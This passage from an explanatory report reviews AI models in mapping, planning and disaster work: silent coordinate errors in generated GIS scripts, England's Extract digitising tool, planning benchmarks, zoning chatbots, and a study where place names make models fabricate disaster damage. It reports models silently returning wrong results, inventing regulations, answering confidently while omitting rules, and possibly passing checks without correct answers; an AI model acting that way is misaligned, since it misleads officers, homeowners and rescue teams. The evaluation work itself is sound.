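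Models make a similar mistake with minus signs. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) found that models from several families wrote 95.163 instead of −95.163 when they drew boxes around places. That moves a town in the central United States to Asia.

The second error is treating degrees as metres. Suppose a planner wants every school within 500 metres of a chemical plant in London. A script can find them by drawing a buffer, a zone that extends a fixed distance from something. If the map data are in degrees, the script has to convert the distance, and dividing 500 metres by 111,000 metres per degree gives 0.0045. That is correct going north or south. At London's latitude, however, a degree of longitude is only about 69.4 km, so going east or west the buffer reaches

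$$0.0045 \times 69{,}400 \approx 310 \text{ metres}$$

The zone is an ellipse that covers only 62% of the intended circle, so the list includes a school 400 metres north of the plant but omits one 400 metres east of it. Skipping the conversion altogether is less dangerous because anyone would notice the error. A buffer of 500 degrees covers the whole world, and the list then includes every school in the database. GeoPandas, a common Python library for map data, prints a warning about buffers in degrees if the data are labelled correctly. But the script still finishes, and the user sees the warning only if the model passes it on.

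The third error is using the wrong coordinate reference system, which shifts a whole map layer. GIS software has one command that labels a layer with the system its coordinates are already in, and another that converts the coordinates to a different system. If a script uses the first command where it needs the second, the coordinates stay the same but refer to different places. Myaydo, the town in Myanmar from the first section, is in UTM zone 46. If its coordinates are labelled as zone 47, they refer to a point about 630 km further east, near the border between Thailand and Laos.

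Smaller shifts are harder to notice. If the wrong datum moves a flood layer 60 metres west, its shape, distances and areas are still right. But parcels in a 60-metre strip along the eastern edge drop out of the flood zone, and those in a similar strip to the west are added. The number of parcels in the zone may hardly change, so checking the total might not reveal the error.

GIS software converts coordinates between reference systems exactly, but the model still has to choose the right conversion. In a pilot for GISclaw, Han and colleagues had models write each script in one go, without running or correcting it. The scripts often had no syntax errors but used the wrong conversion.

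### How often generated code is silently wrong

The largest count comes from Xiao, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *GeoContra*. They asked two large models to write Python scripts for 7,079 tasks in 15 areas around Boston, such as counting the bus stops within a set distance of each school. Three kinds of automatic check then looked for errors:

1. Before running a script, a program looked for known mistakes, such as measuring a distance in degrees or using straight-line distance where the task needed walking distance.
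2. After running it, the program checked the output for missing rows, negative distances and similar faults.
3. It also checked that the script contained the operation the task required, such as a buffer or a shortest path.

If a script failed, the full system sent the list of errors back to the model for repair. These are the results, in per cent:

| Model | Ran | Passed every check | Ran but failed a check |
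| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 90.9 | 47.6 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 with repair | 98.2 | 77.5 | 20.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 94.7 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 with repair | 97.6 | 81.5 | 16.1 |

Without repair, roughly four in ten scripts ran but failed at least one check. In one task, Kimi-K2.5 had to find which footpaths in Somerville crossed the land near water. Its script ran and wrote a file but never tested whether the paths crossed that land.

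The 43% and 37% are approximate rates of silent error, because Xiao and colleagues call a script "spatially correct" if it passes the checks and don't compare every output with a correct answer. A script could fail the checks by using an unusual but valid method, or pass them despite analysing the wrong district. Some of the errors also aren't silent, because an attentive reader would notice them. For example, one DeepSeek-V4 script gave negative travel times to hospitals.

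The improvement from repair needs the same caution, because the checks that guided the repairs also produced the final score. A model could learn to pass the checks without getting the right answer. But the checks are useful in practice, because they expose many errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, and an agency can refuse to use any script that still fails.

The table doesn't separate failures caused by swapped coordinates, wrong units and wrong reference systems. Pothuri and colleagues identified wrong reference systems as a cause in 38 of 1,381 wrong runs (2.8%). The true share is probably higher, because they worked from written notes on each failure, and a list of function names doesn't show whether a conversion used the right system. Another 14% of the wrong runs included every required operation in a valid order but still gave the wrong output, with no visible cause.

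The study's other evidence suggests that reference systems matter more than the 2.8% figure indicates. Before the test, experts marked 244 of the 349 tasks as prone to reference-system trouble. The six models solved 22% of those and, judging by the overall scores, about 28% of the rest. They solved 15% of the tasks with broken or overlapping shapes.

*GeoJSEval* (2025), an older test of mapping code in JavaScript, found a similar pattern. About 75% of GPT-4.1's errors were invalid answers, 9% were syntax errors, and none were runtime crashes.

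### Correct code with wrong data

A correct script can still give a wrong result if a service it calls returns bad data. *Wrong yet Confident* (2026) tested three geocoding services on delivery locations in Bayamón, Puerto Rico. Google's service returned positions for 13,221 addresses, but 10% of these were more than 2 km off, with no error message. Such errors were 20 times rarer with another commercial service and 250 times rarer with a community-run one. An agency should therefore test the geocoder in its own area as well as the model, because a geocoding error could send an ambulance to the wrong street.

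The model can also choose the wrong data. *GeoFaham* (Danish, Hacheme and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose code runs properly but uses the outline of the wrong disaster, or satellite images from outside the relevant dates. The paper's system divides the work among specialised agents and checks each layer's reference system and coverage before using it. On 40 disaster tasks, it scored 0.940 out of 1, compared with 0.879 for Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Its largest gains were in choosing the right data and in getting places and dates right. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 32.7% that Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved on the analysts' tasks. A language model helped to judge the *GeoFaham* results against a list of criteria, whereas the analysts' tasks required an exact match with a correct file.

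Nobody seems to have measured how well such safeguards work in daily use. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (2026), a review of the risks, looked for field tests of two safeguards and found none. One requires a model to call a GIS function instead of stating a location itself, and the other requires it to refuse when the data are insufficient.

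## Zoning and planning: expert-written tests and a government evaluation

Councils in England now use Extract, a tool based on a language model, to turn scanned planning documents into map data. About two-thirds of its drafts need only minor edits, but the team that built it concluded that a person has to check every record. In tests written by planners, newer models read planning maps much better than older ones, but these tests are weak evidence of whether a model can judge a proposal or apply a particular town's rules.

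### How Extract works

Extract handles three kinds of document that limit what owners can do in a particular place. A conservation area is a neighbourhood where extra controls protect historic character. An Article 4 direction removes the right to make certain changes to a property without applying for permission. A tree preservation order makes it illegal to cut down or prune the listed trees without the council's consent.

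England has 190,000 to 240,000 of these documents, according to *Extract evaluation*, by the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI). About nine in ten are tree orders. Councils have published only 20–25% of the documents on the national planning data site. Making a digital record by hand takes 15 minutes to two hours, while Extract usually produces a draft in about two minutes.

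The housing ministry (MHCLG), which developed the tool with i.AI, opened it to every English council on 17 June 2026. By then, 50 planning authorities were using it and had processed over 1,000 documents, according to MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026).

After an officer uploads a scan, Extract takes four steps:

1. It finds the map in the document and cuts it out as an image.
2. It geolocates the map. Road and building names show roughly where the map belongs, and the shapes of roads and buildings let Extract align it with a modern map.
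3. It traces the boundary or marks each tree on the image.
4. It projects the traced shapes onto the modern map, which gives them real coordinates.

The first three steps rely on AI. In the prototype described in MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2025), Google's Gemini read the documents and worked with Segment Anything, a Meta model that outlines objects in pictures, to trace the boundaries. The prototype also chose its own control points to line up the two maps.

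The officer then compares the draft with the original, corrects it and exports the record. Extract traces the outline and places it on the map in separate steps, so an officer can often keep a good outline and move it to the right place.

### Results on 413 documents

i.AI ran Extract on 413 documents that councils had already digitised by hand and compared the results. For conservation areas and Article 4 directions, a draft counted as good if its overlap score with the council's polygon was at least 0.8. For tree orders, at least 80% of the trees and zones had to be roughly in the right place. The ranges below are i.AI's estimates for all such documents in England, and the last three rows show what happened when it ran each test document three times.

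| | Conservation areas | Article 4 directions | Tree orders | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents tested | 211 | 80 | 122 | 413 |
| Good drafts (estimate for England) | 81–89% | 40–58% | 58–72% | 59–72% |
| Good in all three runs | 79% | 39% | 56% | 64% |
| Good in some runs, poor in others | 10% | 19% | 18% | 14% |
| Poor in all three runs | 12% | 42% | 26% | 22% |

The "two-thirds" figure comes from the 59–72% range in the last column. That range is almost the same as the one for tree orders because tree orders make up most of the documents. A council with a backlog of Article 4 directions can expect only about half of the drafts to be good.

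The high score for conservation areas may not apply to old conservation maps. Most of the conservation documents tested were appraisals, which are often recent reports with modern maps, whereas the tree orders and Article 4 directions were scans of the originals.

Extract was better with text. It listed every tree and zone in an estimated 90–97% of tree orders. It correctly gave the date the order was made in 93% of cases, compared with 66% for the councils' own records, many of which left the date blank. When a document did not include this date, Extract occasionally filled in another date from the text.

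The 2025 prototype had higher map scores, but they aren't comparable with the 2026 results. MHCLG Digital reported that 90% of traced shapes had an overlap score of 0.8 and that 82% of boundary centres were within 10% of the shape's diameter from the true centre. The location test is quite lenient. A circular area traced perfectly but misplaced by 10% of its diameter has an overlap score of only 0.77, so it would pass the 2025 location test and fail the 2026 one.

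### What an 80% overlap permits

Suppose a conservation area covers 100 hectares. If the draft lies entirely inside it and covers 80 hectares, the overlap score is

$$\frac{80}{100} = 0.8$$

The draft counts as good even though it omits 20 hectares, which could contain several streets of houses. A draft that covers the whole area plus 25 hectares of unprotected land also scores 0.8 (100 divided by 125). If the area is a square one kilometre wide, a draft with exactly the right shape can be 111 metres out of place and still pass.

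The standard for tree orders is looser. A single tree can be up to 10 metres from its true position, which may put it in the neighbour's garden. A group of trees or a woodland needs an overlap score of only 0.3, so a square wood 100 metres wide can be more than 50 metres out of place. One in five of the trees and zones can miss these limits by any distance. In one tree order from Taverham in Norfolk, Extract merged two separate groups of trees, and the draft still counted as good.

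These thresholds are reasonable for estimating how often an officer would have only minor edits to make. i.AI says that a "good" draft isn't necessarily a correct one. But someone could still read "good" as "accurate enough to publish", and a wrong boundary can be expensive for an owner, as a later section explains.

### Old, rural and crowded maps

The AI step that finds the map in the document almost always works, unless the map is split across several pages. The other AI steps fail for different reasons.

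Geolocation needs landmarks, and rural maps have few. Old maps may show roads and buildings that have since changed, and faded ones may have no readable names. Extract's results therefore depend heavily on the document. It couldn't place one map from Stoke-on-Trent, which showed a single tree under the heading "Oakhill bowling club", with no road names or addresses. A planner from the same council told MHCLG Digital that the data Extract produced for them was "100% accurate", though the sample was small.

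Tracing fails more often when boundaries are dotted or hatched, or when the map is crowded. Extract could not trace the Regent's Canal conservation area in Camden from a map that also showed a second conservation area, listed buildings and development sites.

An officer can easily spot a missing polygon, but a plausible one in the wrong field is harder to notice. Geolocation is most likely to fail in rural areas, where similar-looking fields make this mistake even harder to see.

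### Running the same document three times

Extract can produce different drafts from the same document. The text of *Extract evaluation* reports mixed results for around one in five documents, but its table gives 14%, which agrees with the figures for each document type. A council that mostly digitises tree orders can expect about 18%.

Extract produced at least one good draft out of three for 78% of the documents, and three good drafts for 64%. Running it several times could therefore help, but only if the officer can tell which draft is good. Disagreement between the drafts is a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring, because all three drafts were poor for 22% of the documents and may have contained the same mistake.

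i.AI concluded that Extract is "not suitable to be an automated solution" and that officers must review and correct its output. Its results support this. If a council published every draft unchecked, roughly a third of its records would fall below a standard that already allows large errors.

### Time savings and limits of the evaluation

i.AI estimates that Extract halves the time councils spend on digitising, with a range of 40–55%. For a council with 600 documents, that means 260 hours instead of 515. The government's press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026), repeats the saving of about 255 hours but leaves out i.AI's warning that its confidence in these estimates is low.

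Confidence in the estimates is low because they come from a small number of users in test conditions. i.AI observed that officers took 5 to 20 minutes to check and correct a good draft. It had no data on how long a poor draft takes to fix, so it assumed that fixing one takes as long as starting from scratch. i.AI thinks this is probably too pessimistic, since parts of a poor draft are usually still useful. But officers also need time to discover that a draft is poor.

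The choice of test documents adds to the uncertainty. All 413 had already been digitised, but councils will mainly use Extract on documents that haven't been. If councils digitised their clearest maps first, the remaining maps will be harder for Extract. The test also under-represented councils that hadn't published their data, and it included documents from national park authorities only if a council had also posted them.

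Two more comparisons would make the results much more informative. The first is between two officers' tracings of the same map. i.AI treats the council's polygon as correct, even though it found the manual process prone to error. An overlap score of 0.8 would look better if two officers' tracings scored only 0.9 against each other. The second is between the true boundary and the record an officer finally approves. The evaluation measures the quality of drafts and the time taken to correct them, but not how many errors remain afterwards, which is what matters to a homeowner.

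### Reading planning maps

Extract only copies a boundary, but planners also need to understand what a plan proposes and judge whether it is good. *PlanBench-V* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on these skills with 1,629 questions about 223 planning maps. Most of the maps come from Chinese master plans, a Chinese professional exam and American cities, with a few from places such as London and Tokyo. Eight graduate students and one practising planner wrote the questions, which range from finding the north arrow to comparing the strengths and weaknesses of a scheme.

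The researchers tested 11 models in 2025 and six newer ones in 2026 on the same 300 questions. GPT-4o mini graded each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer. These are some of the results:

| | Recognising map elements | Spatial relations | Evaluating a scheme | Choosing between options | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-Plus (2026) | 1.75 | 1.67 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
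| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2026) | 1.41 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 1.23 | 1.38 | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Mean of 2025 models | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.97 | – |
| Mean of 2026 models | 1.40 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.47 | – |

The best score rose by 27% between the two rounds, and even the weakest 2026 model slightly beat GPT-4o, the best 2025 model.

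Chen and colleagues conclude that evaluating schemes and making decisions remain the central difficulty. The 2025 models did worst at evaluating schemes, but the conclusion is not clearly true of the 2026 models. Their average on that task was 78% higher, the largest improvement on any task, and their lowest average was for recognising map elements. GPT-5.4 did better at evaluating schemes than at any other task except describing maps. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, misreading the map now looks like the bigger problem, as it often was in the general map tests.

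Neither conclusion is very secure. Only 20 questions require evaluating a scheme and nine require making a decision, and all 29 come from the Chinese exam. A few unusual questions could change the result, and a model that does well on them might still misjudge a scheme under another country's rules.

The grading may also reward long answers rather than good judgement. Three graduate students in planning answered 40 questions, five of each type, and scored 1.38 with the same grader. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scores about 1.42 if its results are weighted in the same way, slightly higher than the students. The grader checks answers against a list of key points, which favours long answers that mention everything, and this is a more likely explanation for the model's higher score than better judgement. Chen and colleagues also complain that models give verbose answers without clear priorities,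 whereas a planning committee needs to know which considerations should decide the case.

Qwen3.6-Plus may have had a further advantage, because an older Qwen model drafted the reference answers. Planners corrected and rewrote the drafts, but some of the original wording or choice of points may remain.

Weaker models cited plausible regulations that had no basis in the map, and confused green buffer zones with protected farmland. Even the stronger models of 2025 mixed up local guidelines and national policy. An officer who relied on such an answer could apply the wrong authority's rule to a site.

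### Planning knowledge without maps

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, removed the maps and tested 25 models, most of them small, on 405 written scenarios. Their test, UPBench, has American and Chinese versions and five levels that are meant to require increasingly advanced thinking. The average scores don't fall steadily from one level to the next:

| Level | What the model has to do | Mean score |
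| --- | --- | --- |
| Remember | Choose the one correct statement | 89.6% |
| Understand | Choose all the correct statements | 55.3% |
| Apply | Solve a planning problem | 76.2% |
| Analyse | Decide whether a claim is valid | 81.8% |
| Evaluate | Supply the right technical term | 37.9% |

Deng and colleagues infer that models can recall and analyse planning knowledge but don't properly understand how its concepts relate. The format of the questions is a simpler explanation. Choosing every correct statement is harder than choosing one, because a single mistake can make the whole answer wrong. Deciding whether a claim is valid is easier, since a model that guesses will be right about half the time. The researchers say the pattern remains when they allow for how difficult experts found each question, but that doesn't separate the level of thinking from the question format, because each level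 uses a different one.

The "Evaluate" level is particularly misleading. In one example, the model reads a description of a city with several centres and has to supply the term "multiple nuclei model". This question tests vocabulary and can't show whether a model would make a sensible recommendation on a housing scheme.

The small models also lower the averages considerably. On the American version, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89% on "Understand" and 83% on "Evaluate", and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68% and 72%. These two are also small, fast models, so the largest current models would probably score even higher. Deng and colleagues describe regulatory interpretation as an area of "persistent incapacity" for AI, but they didn't test any of the strongest models.

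The paper's warning about invented regulations is more important for planners. It reports that models often make up specific requirements by blending rules from different places or periods, and that this is the most frequent kind of failure. The example in the main text is weak, because a model with only half a billion parameters wrongly accepted a general statement about Chinese towns but didn't invent a rule. The problem is plausible, especially given the made-up regulations in PlanBench-V, but the paper doesn't establish how common it is.

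The eight models from American developers scored an average of 13.6 points higher on the American version than on the Chinese one, which Deng and colleagues attribute to training data. But three of the eight account for most of the gap, and the other five models' scores on the two versions differ by only 1 to 4 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 97.5% to 40.7% on the easiest questions, which looks more like a technical problem with its answers than a lack of knowledge.

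The American version of UPBench adapts material from a Chinese exam, with Chinese permits replaced by their American equivalents. The benchmark doesn't test a real town's zoning code, so a model could do well on it and still get a local rule wrong, such as the height limit in Minneapolis.

### Chatbots for zoning codes

A homeowner usually wants to know about one property, but the answer is somewhere in a long local code. Purohit and Axelrod (2026), in *Could Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models Help Make Local Zoning Codes*, tested several models on zoning and permit questions using Minneapolis's 467-page code. They note that local leaders are interested in chatbots that answer such questions but hesitate to use tools that nobody has properly vetted.

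In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits the zoning code into passages, finds those that best match the question, and gives them to the model to answer from. This reduces the risk that the model relies on another city's rules or an outdated version, but the answer then depends on whether the search found every relevant passage.

The owner of 12 Mill Lane might ask whether a second house can go on the plot. The search may find the passage that allows two homes in the district. But the minimum plot size might be in a table in another chapter, and a flood-zone rule might forbid new foundations without mentioning a second house. If the search misses those passages, the model can summarise the first one accurately and still give the wrong answer. The models in the Minneapolis test reportedly made this kind of mistake when a question involved several sections, giving confident answers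 that left out important provisions.

A citation lets the owner check that the quoted rule exists, but not that the chatbot has found all the other rules that apply.

### When the zoning map and the text disagree

A chatbot that finds every relevant passage of the zoning code still needs the zoning map, because the map shows which district a property is in and the code gives the rules for that district. The City of Minneapolis' *Missing Middle Housing Zoning Worksheets* tell owners that maps and codes together determine how tall a building can be and which types of home can go where.

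The two can conflict for several reasons:

- One of them is out of date. Minneapolis changed its land-use rules in July 2023 and mapped new zoning districts, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Land use rezoning study*. Anyone who takes a district from an old map and looks it up in the new code may find the wrong rules or none.
- Someone has copied a change incorrectly. A council might rezone plots 4 to 9, for instance, while the new map shows only plots 4 to 8.
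- The line on the map is too thick or too rough to show which side of it a building is on.
- The text contains an exception that the map doesn't show.

When zoning sources conflict, local law determines which one governs, and the ordinance often provides the answer. Many ordinances designate one official map and include rules for reading it, such as treating a line roughly along a street as the centre of that street. Some also state whether the map or the text prevails. If the ordinance doesn't settle the question, the planning authority decides or, in a dispute, a court does. The map on a council's website is often only a convenient copy, so if it differs from the map the council adopted, the adopted one normally prevails.

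When a map and a text conflict, a model should report this rather than just choose the clearer one. It should then find the clause that settles the matter, or refer the question to an officer if there isn't one. Neither UPBench, which has no maps, nor PlanBench-V measures whether models do this.

Extract can also copy a document correctly and still produce an out-of-date record. In a few tests, it listed trees that were missing from the council's digital record. i.AI found that the original order included these trees, but someone had since felled the tree or removed the zone from the order.

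The text can also help catch mapping errors. If an Article 4 direction lists the addresses it affects, a GIS can check whether those addresses fall inside the polygon Extract has drawn. This check would expose a polygon in the wrong village, though it might miss a small error at the edge.

### Augmented Planning Decisions

The UK government is also testing Augmented Planning Decisions, a tool that drafts an initial assessment of a planning application. It handles householder applications, such as those for extensions and loft conversions, which make up nearly 70% of planning applications in England. The tool also sorts the applications and summarises their key information. A planning officer still has to review the assessment and make the decision.

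Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils began trials of an AI tool for planning decisions in May 2026, according to *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. The government has an £8.2 million contract for the tool with Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the AI company Faculty. It wants to cut the average decision time from eight weeks to four and, if the trials succeed, to introduce the tool nationally from 2027.

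*Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), a Google DeepMind post, gives the first published result, which is that a tool called PlanAssist reduced the time for householder assessments by up to 58%. PlanAssist appears to be a new name for Augmented Planning Decisions, since DeepMind developed it with the UK government for the same type of application. *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots* (Blake, 2026) reports that the pilots took place in three councils and that another 12 authorities will follow.

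The 58% is the company's own figure, and "up to" means it is the best result, not the average. It also measures officers' working time, while the government's target is for the total time taken to decide an application. An officer may spend only a few hours on an application that takes eight weeks to decide. Much of the eight weeks is spent waiting, including 21 days for neighbours to comment, so halving the officer's work won't necessarily halve the total time.

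A time saving also doesn't show how often the draft was wrong or whether officers noticed the errors. An officer who accepted every draft without reading it would save the most time. To judge accuracy, the councils would need to have some officers assess the same applications without seeing the draft, and compare the results.

The two government tools may also share errors. MHCLG Digital says Extract could help make the new prototype possible, because the prototype needs digital planning records. If an officer approves an Extract polygon that leaves out one side of a street, a later assessment of a house on that side could wrongly state that no Article 4 direction applies. The officer reviewing that assessment would see no sign that the database result came from a misplaced line on an old scan.

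## Disaster response: damage reports and simulated decisions

Naming the place in a satellite image can change whether a language model reports disaster damage, even when the image and the question stay the same. In a November 2026 experiment with 27 models, replacing the name of an uneventful place with that of a disaster site raised false alarms from 2.5% to 12.6% and the share of real damage detected from 54.5% to 72.7%. In tests of longer disaster tasks, such as finding a shelter reachable without crossing flooded roads, models often chose the wrong tool or data.

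### The place-name experiment

Trained analysts still do much of the work of finding damaged buildings in satellite images. Developers want emergency crews to be able to ask a language model instead, and those requests will normally name the place in the image. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether naming the place changes the model's answer.

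The study used 240 pairs of images from 43 disasters between 2011 and 2024, including earthquakes, hurricanes, wildfires and explosions. One image in each pair showed an area before the disaster, with every building intact, and the other showed the same area afterwards, with damaged buildings. The models saw one image at a time and had to say whether a disaster had damaged or destroyed any buildings in it.

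Only the sentence before the question changed. It might read "This is a satellite image of the port of Beirut, Lebanon", with no mention of the 2020 explosion. In other runs, it named the site of a different disaster, such as Lahaina in Hawaii, or a control place with no well-known disaster, such as Marseille. Some runs left the sentence out. These are the averages for all 27 models, in per cent:

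| Place named in the request | False alarms | Real damage detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.4 | 68.5 |
| The true place | 12.6 | 72.7 |
| Another disaster's place | about 9 | about 65 |
| A control place | 2.5 | 54.5 |

With the true name, the models reported damage more often but were no better at telling damaged areas from intact ones. Their detection rate was 61 points above their false-alarm rate without a name and 60 points above it with the true name.

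Control names lowered damage detection in 26 of the 27 models, including a fall from 53% to 19% in Kimi K3. Chen and colleagues warn that models may therefore miss real damage in places without a famous disaster. That is plausible, but the control name was also false for every image, so some of the fall may come from the mismatch between name and picture rather than from the place's lack of a famous disaster.

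The averages hide large differences between models. Here are six of them, in per cent:

| Model | False alarms: no name | True name | Control name | Detection: no name | True name | Control name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.2 | 34.3 | 10.5 | 85.6 | 90.1 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.7 | 36.2 | 4.9 | 89.0 | 91.7 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.0 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 86.9 |
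| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.5 | 8.9 | 6.4 | 81.2 | 84.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 50.7 | 57.9 | 42.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 44.2 | 50.8 | 31.3 |

An agency's choice of model may matter more than the name it uses. Gemini 3.8 Flash found at least 87% of the damage in all three conditions, with false alarms below 8%. Grok 4.7 almost never raised a false alarm but missed about half of the damage even with the true name. Most models ran with reasoning set to low or off, so these figures may not apply at higher settings.

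The effect also depended on the disaster. Naming southwestern Haiti, the site of a 2021 earthquake, raised false alarms by 28.6 points, and naming the port of Beirut raised them by 25.9 points. Naming the true location slightly reduced false alarms for at least one disaster.

### An example with 1,000 sites

Suppose a storm damages 100 of 1,000 sites and an agency asks a model to check an image of each. At the average rates above, the results would be roughly these:

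| Place named | Damaged sites missed | False alarms | Share of reported sites with real damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control place | 46 | 23 | 71% |
| None | 32 | 67 | 51% |
| Disaster-linked place | 27 | 113 | 39% |

With the disaster-linked name, the model finds 18 more damaged sites than with the control name, but it also raises about 91 more false alarms. If a team visits every reported site, it makes about five wasted trips for each extra damaged site it finds. An agency with plenty of drones might accept that, but one with three rescue teams probably couldn't. The agency should make that choice itself rather than let it depend on how famous the place is.

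These numbers illustrate the trade-off but don't predict results in a real storm. The rates come from a selection of images that favoured heavily damaged scenes, which are probably easier to recognise than a street with a few broken roofs. No human analyst took part, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors a person would have caught.

### Before-and-after images

Emergency mapping teams usually compare an image taken after the disaster with an earlier one. Giving a model both images ought to help, because it can compare them to detect any changes.

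Chen and colleagues tested how naming the place affects false alarms, using 137 post-disaster images of areas where every building had survived. When the models saw only the post-disaster image, naming the place raised false alarms by 5.6 points. When they also saw the pre-disaster image, it raised them by 16.9 points, and the increase appeared in all 27 models.

The experiment doesn't show why this happens. A before-and-after pair may already suggest a disaster, and the model may then use the place name to infer which one. An agency can't assume that an earlier image will correct the bias.

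Besides affecting yes/no answers, a place cue raised models' estimates of the share of damaged buildings in intact scenes by an average of 3 points. It also raised the share of intact scenes in which models drew a box around at least one supposedly damaged building, by 10 points for open-weight models but only 1.9 points for proprietary models.

### Sending a rescue team

The researchers then asked the models to make simulated decisions about post-disaster images from 21 of the events. In one task, the model chose between no action, monitoring, an inspection team and a search-and-rescue team for a single site. It sent one of the two teams to an intact site 7.8 percentage points more often when the request named the place where the disaster happened than when it named a similar place as a control. Some of these errors would be mild, since an inspection team may be a sensible precaution.

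In the other task, models had to send one search-and-rescue team to either a damaged site or an intact one. One site had the disaster-linked name and the other had the control name. Models sent the team to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when that site had the disaster-linked name than when it had the control name. The effect appeared in 26 of the 27 models.

Both images came from the same disaster, so one of the two names was always false. After a real tornado, two damaged streets would usually be in the same town, so its name couldn't bias a comparison between them. The bias would matter more to a national agency comparing towns with different histories, such as New Orleans and a small town hit by the same hurricane.

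### Evidence that past disasters cause the shift

Several results suggest that when a place name makes the models more likely to report damage, they are drawing on what they learned about particular disasters rather than on a general association, such as one between a region and war.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of a typical request separately. The country, the coordinates and the date each raised the false-alarm rate by less than 2 percentage points. The place name raised it by 6.5 points, averaged over three wordings of the question, and the name of the event, such as "Hurricane Laura", raised it by 14.2. The rate rose from 7.4% with no cue to 21.6% when the request included both the place name and the month and year of the disaster.

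The models also predicted damage 80.3% of the time when they were given the place and date but no image. Adding a real image of intact buildings reduced this to 23.9%. When the image was a plain grey square, the models reported damage 9.2% of the time with the place and date and 0.8% without them.

When the researchers changed the date in the request, the proprietary models gave no extra false alarms for dates they identified as before the disaster. For later dates, the extra false alarms became less common over the two years after the disaster but didn't disappear.

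The most direct evidence comes from four disasters in 2025 and 2026. The researchers tested each model only on the ones it didn't recognise. Open-weight models didn't raise more false alarms when they were told the place and date of these disasters (the rate went from 5.9% to 3.6%), but the rate rose to 23.7% when the same images were labelled with the names and dates of famous disasters. The evidence is weaker for proprietary models, whose rate rose from 1.4% to 3.5% with the unfamiliar disasters and to 7.3% with the famous ones. Most of those models recognised two of the four disasters, which left only two to test.

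The researchers also probed the internal states of ten open-weight models. The probe could separate damaged from intact areas equally well with and without the place and date, so adding them hadn't degraded the information the models took from the image. The researchers then prevented the rest of the request from drawing on the words that gave the place and date. In the nine models where those words had increased false alarms, the false alarm rate fell from 32.8% to 11.3%, slightly below the 13.6% rate when the request omitted them. This suggests that sharper images alone wouldn't solve the problem.

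Some of the results with dates need further caution because images from before the disaster were paired with the month it happened. Chen and colleagues call the added information non-misleading, but that date is wrong for those images, and a person who trusted it would also expect to see damage. The result for the nine models does not have this problem because it uses images from after the disaster, for which the date was roughly right.

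These findings strongly suggest that remembered disasters cause much of the shift. The study did not include a decisive test, which would remove one disaster from a model's knowledge and check whether that disaster's effect disappeared.

Place and date may affect larger models more because these models retain more from training. Across 17 models from three families, the effect grew by 11 points for each tenfold increase in size. But it was fairly small for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both strong recent models, at least when the request gave only the place name.

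### What each safeguard costs

Chen and colleagues tested common safeguards on requests that gave both the place and the date. Without a safeguard, giving both details raised false alarms by 14.5 points. The table shows how much of that increase remained, how detection of real damage changed, and how many cases still received an answer.

| Safeguard | Remaining increase in false alarms (points) | Change in detection (points) | Cases answered |
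| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.5 | – | 100% |
| Tell the model to use only the image | 3.3 | −21.3 | 100% |
| Also let it answer "unsure" | 3.8 | −20.0 | 96.6% |
| Ask it to list visible damage first | 9.5 | −4.8 | 99.5% |
| Ask it to criticise and revise its answer | 6.3 | −14.6 | 99.7% |
| Withhold damage reports with confidence below 95 out of 100 | 4.0 | −20.8 | 73.8% |
| Keep an answer only if five attempts agree | 13.0 | +0.3 | 82.7% |
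| Take a majority vote of all 27 models | 12.3 | +3.7 | 100% |
| Add an estimate from damage-detection software | 8.2 | −3.6 | 100% |
| Withhold answers that change when the place and date are added | 0 | +2.2 | 83.5% |

(The test with five attempts used 19 models, for which the original increase was 13.1 points.)

Telling models to use only the image reduced false reports of damage, but it also made them miss more real damage. The share of damaged sites they identified fell by 21 points, which means missing 21 more sites in a storm that damages 100.

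Asking for a confidence score isn't much better, because the models were nearly as confident in false alarms caused by the place and date (median 85 out of 100) as in correct detections (median 90). Repeating the question didn't help because the models usually made the same mistake again. Asking another model may not help much either, since different models often raised the same false alarms.

Specialised software reduced the effect but did not remove it. Even when the researchers gave the models the true share of damaged buildings, an increase of 6.6 points remained. It was 4.2 points when the researchers asked the models to weigh the estimate against the image, and 9.0 when they told them to use their own judgement. An agency with good damage-detection software should therefore show the software's results to analysts directly, rather than only through a language model.

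The last row of the table looks like the best option for an agency that has analysts. The agency asks each question twice, with and without the place and date, and sends the 16.5% of cases with conflicting answers to a person. The zero in that row is automatic because the method discards every answer that changed. The method doesn't catch false alarms that occur in both versions, and these made up a slightly larger share of the remaining intact cases.

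Extra training on satellite images gave mixed results. GeoChat, an older model trained this way, showed an effect of 44 points relative to control places, six times that of its base model. TEOChat, also trained this way, showed a smaller effect than its base model but detected 30 points less real damage.

### Leaving out the name

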